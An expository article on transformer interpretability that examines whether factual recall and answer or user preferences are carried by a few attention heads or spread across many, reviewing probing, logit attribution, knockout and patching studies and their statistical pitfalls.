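# Whether factual and preference signals in language models sit in a few attention heads or are spread across many

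## Attention heads and what "localized" and "distributed" mean

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It has a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which are small units that work in parallel and copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Models of the size researchers usually analyze have between about five hundred and two thousand heads. Some researchers report that a handful of heads carries a given fact, answer or preference. Others look for such a handful but find the signal spread throughout the model. They often mean different things by "signal" and "carry", so this section defines those terms first.

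### How a head works

At each token position, the model keeps a running vector of numbers called the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 entries, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). Every attention head adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. So does every MLP (multilayer perceptron), the other kind of component in a layer, which processes each position separately.

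Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, wrote out the calculation in a form that suits the study of single heads. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. Each head has four matrices of learned weights, here Q, K, V and O. The head multiplies xᵢ by Q to get a query, and it multiplies the stream at each position j up to i by K to get a key. The dot product of query and key gives a score for the pair of positions, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

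Aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √d )

Here d is the length of the query vector. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of the field, explain the division by √d as a guard against vanishing gradients. When Aᵢⱼ is large, researchers say that the head "attends" from position i to position j. The head then mixes the vectors V xⱼ, known as values, in these proportions and passes the mixture through O:

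outputᵢ = O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

So queries and keys determine where a head attends, while the value and output matrices determine what it writes once it attends there. A layer with H heads adds up all their outputs:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + output¹ᵢ + output²ᵢ + … + outputᴴᵢ

These formulas leave out a normalisation step. Textbooks usually describe the last stage as stacking the results of all heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the additive form, since one can split the large matrix into one block per head. The additive form makes research on single heads practical, because one can delete a single term without changing the other heads in that layer. Later layers can still change, because they take the altered stream as input.

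Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, "of". Earlier work found that early MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject and store them in the stream at the last token of its name. An attention head whose query at "of" matches the key at "Colosseum" gives "Colosseum" a large weight. The head's value and output matrices then convert some of the stored information into a vector that makes "Italy" more likely, and the head adds this vector to the stream at "of".

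A model's total number of attention heads is its number of layers multiplied by the number of heads per layer. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists totals for six models, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the dimensions of the newer Qwen3 family. For Qwen2.5 3B, Bair and colleagues list 32 layers and 512 heads, but the developer's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 36 layers, which makes 576 heads. The table uses the developer's figure.

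| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 512 | Bair and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 672 | Bair and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 576 | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 28 | 784 | Bair and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | Bair and colleagues |
| Qwen3 4B and 8B | 36 | 32 | 1,152 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
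| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 40 | 1,920 | Bair and colleagues |

These are counts of query heads. In all of these models, several query heads share one set of keys and values (in Qwen3 8B, 32 query heads share 8 sets), so heads in the same group are less independent than one might assume from the totals. The newer Qwen 3.5 models replace ordinary attention in some layers with gated DeltaNet, which needs less compute, so multiplying layers by heads overcounts their attention heads.

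### Factual signal, answer preference, user preference

A factual signal is the part of a model's activations (the numbers it computes while it runs) that makes the model more likely to output the correct attribute of a subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute. In the prompt above, these are the Colosseum, "is in the country of", and Italy. The attribute may come from the model's weights, as it does here, or from the prompt, as it would if an earlier sentence had placed an invented building in Norway.

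An answer preference is how far the model leans towards one of a fixed set of answers, right or wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give an exact definition for yes-or-no questions. Let S(yes) be the log-probability that the model assigns to continuing the text with "yes", and S(no) the same for "no". If an answer has several acceptable wordings, one adds up their probabilities before taking the logarithm. The preference is then the log-odds

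δ = S(yes) − S(no)

and the corresponding probability of "yes", counting only these two answers, is 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)). At δ = 0 the model is evenly split. At δ = 2 "yes" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "no", which gives 0.881, and δ = −2 gives 0.119. The rest of the vocabulary drops out. A model that gives "yes" 0.74% and "no" 0.1% has the same δ, near enough, as one that gives them 74% and 10%. The value also depends on the wordings chosen, and for that reason Zhang, Chen and colleagues decline to call it a belief.

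This definition does not refer to truth. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3 4B 64 problems of the form "is a + b greater than c + d?" and tracked δ before the verdict appeared. The model answered 84.4% correctly. In every trajectory where the preference settled early, it matched the model's eventual verdict, including eight where that verdict was wrong. A head could therefore carry a strong answer preference and no factual signal.

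The two overlap in practice because researchers can also measure factual recall as a difference, such as the score of "Italy" minus the score of "Spain". This choice affects which heads they find. A head that raises every country's score by the same amount helps the model produce a country but adds nothing to the difference. Chughtai and colleagues criticize an influential earlier study on these grounds. It used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and scored heads by "Mary" minus "John", which left out whatever makes the model predict a name next. A study may therefore find only a few heads partly because its metric cancels out the others.

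"Preference" has a second meaning in this literature, and findings about one kind of preference are not evidence about the other. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, use it for a particular user's tastes, meaning the style and topics that a personalised headline or tweet should match. They mask one head at a time, measure how much less probable the user's reference text becomes, and call the heads with the largest losses "Preference Heads". This kind of preference concerns whole passages rather than a choice between two answers. It also varies from person to person, so they look for separate sets of heads for different clusters of users.

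### Four operations and what each can answer

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a quantity such as δ from activations, to test whether they contain that information in a readable form. A knockout (or ablation) replaces a head's output with zeros, an average or a value from another input, to test whether the behaviour depends on that head. Steering changes an activation during a run, usually by adding a vector to it, to test whether the change affects the output. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another, for instance from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum prompt, to test whether the difference between the two runs passes through that activation.

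Probing is the only one of these methods that doesn't change the model's computation, so it cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. For example, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that a large number of heads in Qwen3 4B predicted δ well, but steering the best predictors did not move δ more reliably than steering randomly chosen heads.

The interventions also have limitations. Setting a head's output to zero can put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use, and Kadem and Zheng note that replacing the output with its average reduces that risk. Knockouts also test only whether heads are necessary for a behaviour, not whether they are sufficient. Testing sufficiency means keeping a set of heads, removing the rest and checking whether the behaviour survives. Bair and colleagues found heads that Llama and Qwen models need for mathematics or code, but in preliminary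 tests the models did poorly when only those heads were left. Such heads are not a circuit, which is a subgraph of components and connections that carries out the behaviour.

### "Localized" as a number

A signal is localized if a small set of heads accounts for most of some effect, and does so better than comparable heads. To measure this, one can choose a behaviour, an intervention and a share of the effect, say 80%, and look for the smallest number of heads, k, that reaches that share. In practice nobody finds the true minimum because there are too many combinations to test. Llama 3.1 8B has about nine trillion different sets of five heads. Researchers instead score each head separately and add heads from the highest score down until they reach the share, which gives an upper limit on k. There is no agreed cut-off for "small", and k = 5 out of 1,024 heads means little without knowing the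 share and the intervention used.

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement of this kind on true-or-false questions. The team gave Llama 3.1 8B one prompt that asked for honest answers and another that told it to lie. They patched each head's average output from the lying runs into the honest run and measured the gap between the scores of "True" and "False". Patched alone, a handful of heads in the middle layers had a large effect, while most heads had little or none. The team then patched the top k heads together for every k from 1 to 30, and a handful was enough to recover most of the change in behaviour. An equal number of random heads produced almost none. This is good evidence that the model's answer preference under an instruction to lie is localized, but it does not show that the heads store the facts in question.

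The comparison with random heads matters as much as the share. If the effective heads are in the middle layers, middle-layer heads may have large effects in general, and almost any set of them would look special next to random heads from the whole model. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, uses a stricter control that matches each selected head with a random unselected head from the same layer and repeats the draw 20 times. A second version also matches the heads on how much they attend to the image. The draws must be repeated because random sets differ a good deal. *Inherited Heads* (2026), on audio models, warns that when the effect is no larger than the spread between draws, chance can determine whether the selected heads show a larger or smaller effect than the random ones.

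A signal is distributed when many heads carry it, and this can happen in three ways.

- **Additive:** many heads each contribute a part, and the parts sum to the effect.
- **Redundant:** several heads can do the same job, so that others cover the loss of any one.
- **Jointly required:** the effect appears only when the heads work together, and losing one of them destroys it.

Chughtai and colleagues describe factual recall as additive. Some heads raise the scores of answers connected with the Colosseum, such as Rome and Italy, while others raise the scores of countries, such as Italy and Spain. "Italy" scores highest because both groups raise it. *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on choosing which heads can use a less compute-intensive form of attention, cautions that disabling one head understates its role when a backup head compensates.

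Knocking out heads one at a time can give a misleading measure of their contribution. Suppose two heads together add 4 units to the score of the correct answer. If their contributions are equal and additive, removing either head lowers the score by 2, and the two losses sum to the true total of 4. If the heads are redundant, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so the losses sum to 0. If both heads are required, removing either one lowers the score by 4, so the losses sum to 8. An experimenter who removed only one head at a time would conclude that the redundant heads were irrelevant. Removing each head alone and then both together would let the experimenter distinguish the three cases.

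All of this assumes that the head is the right unit to count, which is open to doubt. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks attention weights into smaller components and finds that most of these components extend over several heads, though the paper describes this as only indirect evidence that the computation is also spread across heads.

### Why it matters where the signal sits

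People want short lists of heads so that they can explain, monitor or edit a model's behaviour. An explanation that names five heads is at best incomplete if two hundred others contribute as much. A monitor that reads only those five can miss a signal that reaches the output by another route, and an edit that disables them can fail because other components take over their function. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues build a personalisation method on such a list, the Preference Heads. At each token, they compare the model's predictions with and without these heads and amplify the difference. This might improve the text even if user preference were spread over the whole model, since masking many other sets of heads could also yield a useful contrast. Better text alone would therefore be weak evidence that user preference is localized in the chosen heads.

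## What can be read from individual heads

Researchers usually begin a shortlist of heads with head screening, in which they score every head and keep the top scorers as candidates. They typically compute the scores from each head's output while the model runs normally, so one pass over the prompts can rank a thousand heads.

### Two ways to score a head

One method fits a separate probe to each head. Suppose the aim is to find heads that carry the answer preference δ on yes-or-no questions. For each question n, the researcher records δₙ and the head's mixture of values at the last token, before the head multiplies it by its output matrix O. Call this vector zₙ. In Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 / 32 = 128 entries. Ridge regression then finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

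Σₙ (δₙ − w · zₙ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The sum is the squared prediction error. The term with λ penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. The head's score is the correlation between the probe's predictions and the measured δ on questions the probe has not seen. Zhang and colleagues screened the 1,152 heads of Qwen3 4B with a linear readout of this kind.

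Direct logit attribution needs no training. At the end of a run, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row uₜ for each token t in the vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, the raw score that a softmax later turns into a probability. Since the stream is a sum of the outputs of heads and MLPs, each logit is a sum too, and the term that belongs to head h is

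attributionʰ(t) = uₜ · outputʰ / s

where s is the factor by which the final normalisation step scales the stream. For a choice between two one-token answers, putting u(yes) − u(no) in place of uₜ gives the head's direct contribution to δ. Chughtai and colleagues took the formula one step further. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions j, so they split its attribution in the same way, into terms uₜ · (Aᵢⱼ O V xⱼ) / s. They could then say how much of a head's push towards "Italy" came from "Colosseum" and how much from "country".

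A linear probe and direct logit attribution both apply a linear function to a head's output. The probe learns its weights from data, whereas attribution takes them from the unembedding, the model's last step. A probe can therefore pick up information that the unembedding doesn't use. Attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the next token, so a head that works entirely by passing information to later heads can score zero.

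### How head outputs add up to a fact

Chughtai and colleagues applied direct logit attribution to Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They hand-wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of", and kept only those where the correct answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. They also listed two kinds of wrong answer for each prompt: other attributes of the subject (for the Colosseum, "Rome" or "ruins") and other attributes that fit the relation ("Albania" or "Egypt").

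They classified heads by which tokens the contribution to the correct answer came from. In a *subject head*, the subject tokens contribute on average more than ten times as much as the relation tokens. In a *relation head*, the relation tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the subject tokens. The rest are *mixed heads*. They concede that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

Subject heads raise the scores of the subject's attributes, regardless of which attribute the prompt is about. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball". Relation heads raise many answers of the right type, mostly regardless of the subject. Swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes did not reduce performance on average. Mixed heads respond to both the subject and the relation. The MLP layers at the last token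 behave much like relation heads, but over a wider range of answers. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, their summed output favoured Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia, and France did not stand out.

To show how these pieces combine, the table gives the attributions, in logits, of two mixed heads on the Colosseum prompt (head 22 in layer 23 and head 8 in layer 26). The last two rows are sums.

| Head | Token | From subject tokens | From relation tokens | Total |
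|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 22 | Italy | 0.960 | 0.304 | 1.257 |
| Layer 23, head 22 | Rome | 0.722 | 0.220 | 0.938 |
| Layer 26, head 8 | Italy | 0.963 | 0.109 | 1.072 |
| Layer 26, head 8 | Rome | 1.110 | 0.095 | 1.206 |
| Both | Italy | 1.923 | 0.413 | 2.329 |
| Both | Rome | 1.832 | 0.315 | 2.144 |

The layer 26 head alone favours Rome, the wrong answer. Adding the layer 23 head puts Italy ahead by 0.185, a thin margin that components that raise countries but not cities can widen. The model's final ranking is Italy, Albania, then Rome. Both runners-up fit only part of the question, since Albania has no connection to the Colosseum and Rome is not a country.

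Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern the "additive motif" and illustrate it with divisibility by six. A network could memorise the multiples of six, or it could add one point if a number is even, add one point if it is divisible by three, and subtract 1.5 from the total. Only multiples of six score above zero, because neither test is enough by itself.

Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, excluding several components that reduced it. The heads together therefore account for about 70% of the direct effect. The team also cut each group's direct path to the output and measured the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer. For the country prompts, it rose from 0.51 to about 4.1 without relation heads, 2.4 without mixed heads, 1.8 without subject heads and 1.6 without MLPs.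 Some groups were nearly dispensable for other relations. Cutting the subject heads raised the loss on sports by only 17%, and cutting the relation heads raised it by only 11% on questions about nutrients.

The paper does not report how many heads are needed for, say, 80% of the effect, but its figures show that those heads would differ from fact to fact. The layer 26 head raises "France" by 1.9 logits for the Eiffel Tower. For the Taj Mahal, the token it raises most is "Paris", by only 0.2 logits, and "India" ranks below 22,000th in its output.

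Later findings still fit the additive picture but make the categories less distinct. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that produced "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation tokens. When they blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject's name, the head went back to raising the same sports for every player. An earlier head had evidently copied the athlete's sport onto the relation tokens, where the relation head read it. They expect larger models to have more elaborate circuits of this kind.

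Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed factual recall through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, by comparing 40 snapshots with the finished model. For every predicted token, they traced the computation backwards from the output and kept only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. The number of active heads grew from 113 in the earliest snapshot to 423 in the finished model, or 41% of all heads. Of these, 233 were general heads that contributed to predicting many kinds of tokens, 78 were specific to the answers of one relation, and 99 to the answers of individual facts. The counts depend on the thresholds, but factual recall in this model appears to involve many more than a few heads.

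Individual heads also changed function during training. Hakimi and colleagues compared the answer-specific heads of the finished model with those of the last snapshot before it and found an overlap of only 0.2, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets. However, that snapshot was taken 838 billion tokens into a training run of more than 2.5 trillion, so much of the training happened between the two.

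### Answers from the prompt and answers from memory

Some heads might carry facts recalled from the weights, and others facts read from the prompt. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for this division in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their score is broader than direct logit attribution because a head also gets credit for what it passes on to later components. Their method distributes the logit of the answer y backwards, layer by layer, over everything that helped to produce it. A head's score Rʰ(y) is the sum of the positive credit that its output receives.

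The team computed this score in two settings. In the open-book setting, the model read a passage with a false answer, such as a text that makes the boxer Mike Tyson a firefighter, and repeated the false answer. In the closed-book setting, it got no passage and answered correctly from memory. Each head then received a difference score:

Dʰ = average Rʰ(false answer), open book − average Rʰ(correct answer), closed book

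The "in-context heads" are the 100 heads with the highest D, and the "parametric heads" are the 100 with the lowest. In Llama, each group is about a tenth of the model's heads.

To check the ranking, the team disabled the heads and measured recall, roughly the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. In Llama, disabling 20 heads in the setting where they should matter lowered recall by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset. Disabling all 100 lowered it by 44% to 69%, while disabling random heads barely changed it. Heads chosen on one set of questions had similar effects on another.

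The in-context and parametric heads were not fully separate. Removing parametric heads had little effect when the model had a passage to read, and recall rose slightly when the passage contained false answers. But removing in-context heads also hurt closed-book answers, which the model gives without a passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that some of these in-context heads process the question itself, and they divide the group further into "task heads" and "retrieval heads". When they inserted the recorded outputs of Llama's task heads into a biography with no question attached, the model answered the missing question with a recall of 94.75, against 18.00 for random heads. Raising the retrieval heads' attention to a poem title hidden in the text made the model copy it (93.45 against 15.94). The parametric heads did less well, as their outputs carried a person's attributes over to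 a question about someone else with a recall of 38.84, against 6.68 for random heads.

These results support real specialisation in groups much larger than five or ten heads. They cannot show how large the groups are, because the team selected the top 100 heads in all three models and could have done so whatever the groups' actual size.

They also built a small monitor that measures how strongly each retrieval head raises the next token's score. A linear probe combines these measurements to predict whether an answer comes from the passage or from memory. Its AUC was between 0.94 and 0.98 in the three models, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Such a monitor only needs the information to be present in the heads it reads, even if the same information is also present elsewhere.

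### Heads that write the answer letter

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest count of heads from direct logit attribution, for an answer preference. It studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads, picks A, B, C or D on multiple-choice questions. Each head and MLP was scored by its contribution to the correct letter's logit minus its average contribution to all four letters' logits, over 128 prompts. Only 32 heads (0.6% of the model's total) and 13 MLPs made up 80% of the summed positive effect.

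The most important of the 32 heads that Lieberum and colleagues identified, which they call "correct letter" heads, attend from the last token to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. Other heads attend to all four letters about equally, or mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer is. Copying a letter is a separate skill from knowing the answer. A Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when it had to name the letter, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but 32% when it was scored on the text of the options. Lieberum and colleagues did not study how the model retrieves knowledge, so the 32 heads don't show where the facts are.

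The score also omits part of the mechanism by design. It cancels the effect of any component that raises all four letters equally, and the 80% leaves out components that work against the correct letter. The team also measured the total effect of each of the 45 components by activation patching and found that it tracked the direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the highest direct effect had a much smaller total effect. Head 18 in layer 24 had a large total effect because it moves information about the content of the correct option to the last token, where the correct letter heads use it.

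Correct letter heads also turned out to have a narrower role than their name suggests. When the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters and repeated a test that patched these heads' attention, the patching recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads seemed not to contribute at all, though Chinchilla did badly on that version.

### Why a high score is weak evidence of localization

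Kahardipraja et al. and Lieberum et al. were right to follow their screens with interventions, because heads in later layers read a residual stream that earlier components have already written to. Suppose a component in layer 10 writes the preference δ along some direction g, adding δ·g to the stream at position j. Any later head that attends to position j computes V xⱼ, which contains δ·(V g). Unless V maps g to zero, the head's output includes δ times a fixed vector, which a linear probe can detect if other material in the output doesn't drown it out. In principle, hundreds of later heads could score well even if only one component wrote the preference. Wide decodability is therefore poor evidence that the mechanism is distributed, and a high score for one head is also poor evidence that it is localized.

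This happens in the Colosseum example, where 0.304 of the layer 23 head's push towards "Italy" comes from the relation tokens. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the earlier relation tokens from attending to the subject, "Italy" fell from first to sixteenth place in that part of the head's output. Part of the apparent contribution from "is in the country of" was therefore information about the Colosseum that another head had moved there.

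*Hidden Commitment* (2026), which studies how models silently settle on one of two answers, reports a similar lag between layers. Across 30 test items, a difference between the two answers' first tokens was typically readable from about layer 4 or 5, but the internal direction the paper uses to mark commitment appeared only at layer 11. The paper therefore treats the direction as a downstream readout of a preference that already exists.

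A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the activations encode the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Because the tags have no linguistic content, a probe can only memorise which tag goes with which word. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The neural network's accuracy on parts of speech therefore gives far less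 information about ELMo, even though it nearly matches the linear probe's.

Ranking by selectivity can reverse a ranking by probe accuracy, so the choice of measure matters when ranking heads. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe on any task it can solve by memorising words.

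For a continuous target such as δ, a researcher can shuffle the values among the prompts and fit the probe again. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times and reports 1 − (probe error / average error after shuffling), which is 0 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter shuffle. It tests whether probes can predict which of a model's intermediate states will lead to success when patched into another run. Because earlier states succeed more often, a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position, so the paper shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat this control.

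*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that the random labels in control tasks isolate the probe's own learning. Its method, which probes a model by prompting it, reached 74.48% on random tags, although other tests in the paper had marked it as the most selective of the probes. Even a good control result doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

Screening many heads and picking the best also inflates the top score. If a model has 1,150 heads, none of which carries any information about δ, and each is scored by its correlation with δ on about 100 fresh prompts, the correlations will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Each head then has about a 1 in 740 chance of scoring above 0.3, so one or two of the 1,150 can be expected to do so. The best score will typically be a little above 0.3, and the tenth best will still be about 0.24. A paper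 that reported only these top ten would seem to have found a small group of preference heads.

The same effect can make a distributed signal look localized. If every head had a true correlation of 0.5 with δ, the measured values on 100 prompts would range from about 0.2 to 0.7, and the top heads would rank highest only by chance. This range assumes that the heads' errors are independent. Heads that read the same stream make similar errors, which narrows the spread, so the inflation in a real model is probably smaller. Scoring heads on the prompts used to fit the probes would inflate the top correlations much more, because a probe with 128 weights and no penalty can usually fit any set of values on 100 prompts perfectly.

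Two precautions take little effort. One can pick the heads on half of the prompts and report their scores on the other half, or repeatedly shuffle δ, rerun the entire screen and record the best score. If the best head scores 0.35 with the real δ and shuffled screens often reach 0.33, the real score is barely above what chance can produce.

### What screening is good for

Screening is still useful because patching every head takes far more compute. Patching each of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads separately on 128 prompts would take 655,360 runs of a 70-billion-parameter model. Direct logit attribution scored all the heads from 128 runs, leaving Lieberum and colleagues only 45 components to patch. Patching all 45 together, from one question into another with a different answer, recovered most of the model's accuracy. That result is much better evidence than the attribution scores, but the team would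 hardly have known which 45 components to patch without the scores.

If a screen ranks a head highly but the head does nothing, disabling or steering it will reveal the mistake. But a head that the screen ranks low normally isn't tested this way, even if the behaviour depends on it. Direct logit attribution is most likely to miss heads that act through other heads, so there is reason to also disable some heads that no screen selected.

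## Knockout studies that point to a few heads

Several teams have reported large losses after disabling two to fifty heads, and these results are the best evidence that a few heads can matter a lot.

A large loss in accuracy after disabling a head doesn't by itself show that the head is specialised, because a model needs some heads for nearly every task. When Bair and colleagues disabled a single head in Llama 3.1 8B, L1H29 (layer 1, head 29, counting from zero), accuracy fell by 81 percentage points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on four general benchmarks. On one set of programming problems, the model answered every question with a function that tests whether a number is prime. Someone who had tested only mathematics might have concluded that the head was specific to mathematics. Knockout studies therefore need to check that the behaviour in question suffers much more than unrelated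 tasks do. Some teams run several unrelated benchmarks for this purpose, and others run none.

### Facts recalled from the weights

An early study by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked connections between positions instead of removing heads. These connections, called attention edges, are the paths by which one position reads from another, such as the path from "Colosseum" to "of" in the Colosseum prompt. The study blocked an edge by setting its attention weight Aᵢⱼ to zero. According to the summary by Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) in *Competition of Mechanisms*, the main finding was that late attention layers pick the right attribute out of the information stored at the subject and write it to the last position. This narrows down the layers and positions involved in recall, but it doesn't show how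 many heads in those layers are involved.

Ortu and colleagues looked for individual heads, mainly in GPT-2 small, an older model with 117 million parameters and 144 heads. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", in which the text contradicts the model's memory. Across 10,000 prompts, the model repeated the false answer 96% of the time. The team measured how much more each head raised the logit of the false answer than the logit of the true one. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, strongly favored the true answer and accounted for almost 70% of the model's total contribution in its favor. Disabling both cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

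That 84% relative loss amounts to about 350 answers out of 10,000, and the model almost always gives the false answer anyway. Ortu and colleagues report no comparison with random heads and no test on unrelated tasks, so the experiment cannot show that the damage is specific to these heads or this task.

Both heads favour the true answer by attending mainly to the false answer in the prompt ("Google") and lowering its logit. They raise the logit of the true answer, "Apple", by less than the average for their layers. McDougall and colleagues had already identified the same two heads in 2023 as heads that suppress copying. The knockout therefore found heads that make the model less likely to repeat the prompt, and there is no sign that these heads carry the fact itself. A score based on the difference between the two answers' logits can't distinguish these roles, because it rises whether a head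 raises the true answer's logit or lowers the false one's.

Ortu and colleagues also tried the opposite of a knockout. They strengthened the suppression by multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer by five, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, boosting three heads in the same way raised the share from 30% to 50%. They tried multipliers of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and kept the one that worked best.

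Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts about capital cities and their countries. They found that more heads favoured the remembered answer, some of them in early layers, but according to Ortu and colleagues, they had less success in getting more true answers by scaling up attention. Ortu and colleagues suggest that their own wider range of topics, the wording of the prompts or their narrower intervention might explain the difference.

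A replication by Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, gives more reason for caution. The original study was supposed to include only facts that the model predicts correctly, but the replication found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts when the misleading sentence was absent. After rebuilding the dataset, Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed the main pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. Boosting L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%. They call this boost an "ablation", but it is different from the knockout that produced the fall to 0.65%, and their main experiments do not repeat that knockout.

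The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. One head, L27H20, clearly favoured the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread across more heads. Disabling L27H20, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer by a factor of five, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism is spread across more heads in Llama or direct logit attribution fails to find the right ones.

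Rewording the prompt worked about as well as changing the heads. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small preferred the true answer in 49.8% of cases without any intervention. Boosting the two heads as well raised this to 94%, but only among prompts where the model gave one of the two expected answers. It now gave some other answer for about 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts, so the true answer ranked first in 64% of all cases. This would be expected if the heads suppress the false answer without supplying the true one. The prompt's first word also had an effect. With the boost, the model gave true answers to 50% of prompts that began with "Validate" and 31% of those that began with "Review".

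The results also depended on topic. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts are about vehicles or computers and electronics, and nearly all of these ask which company makes a product. The product's name usually begins with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator", so a model can find the answer in the prompt without recalling anything. When Dotsinski and colleagues boosted the two heads, true answers outnumbered false ones only in these two categories and in internet and telecoms. Some of the apparent factual recall in the original experiment may therefore be copying from the subject's name.

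### Facts read from the prompt

Evidence for localization is stronger when the fact is in the prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for heads that copy facts out of long texts and named them retrieval heads. They hid a short statement, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head scored when the token it attended to most was in the needle and was also the token the model output.

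Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, argue that scoring heads by attention misses those that read one word and write another. Suppose the needle connects a person called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the answer is "Yuki". One head might give "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but write nothing that favours "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 but raises "Yuki" a lot. A score based on attention would rank the first head higher.

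Their alternative, called LOCOS, splits a head's direct logit attribution by position, as Chughtai and colleagues did, and then compares the needle with the rest of the text. Let cⱼ be the amount by which the head's output from position j raises the logit of the correct answer token. If the needle has n tokens and the whole text has N, the score is

score = Σ(j inside the needle) cⱼ − [n / (N − n)] · Σ(j outside the needle) cⱼ

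averaged over the answer tokens in trials that the model gets right. The factor in square brackets scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. If a needle of 20 tokens contributes 1.3 and the other 2,000 tokens contribute 5 in total, the score is 1.3 − 0.01 × 5 = 1.25. A head that favours the same token wherever it looks scores close to zero.

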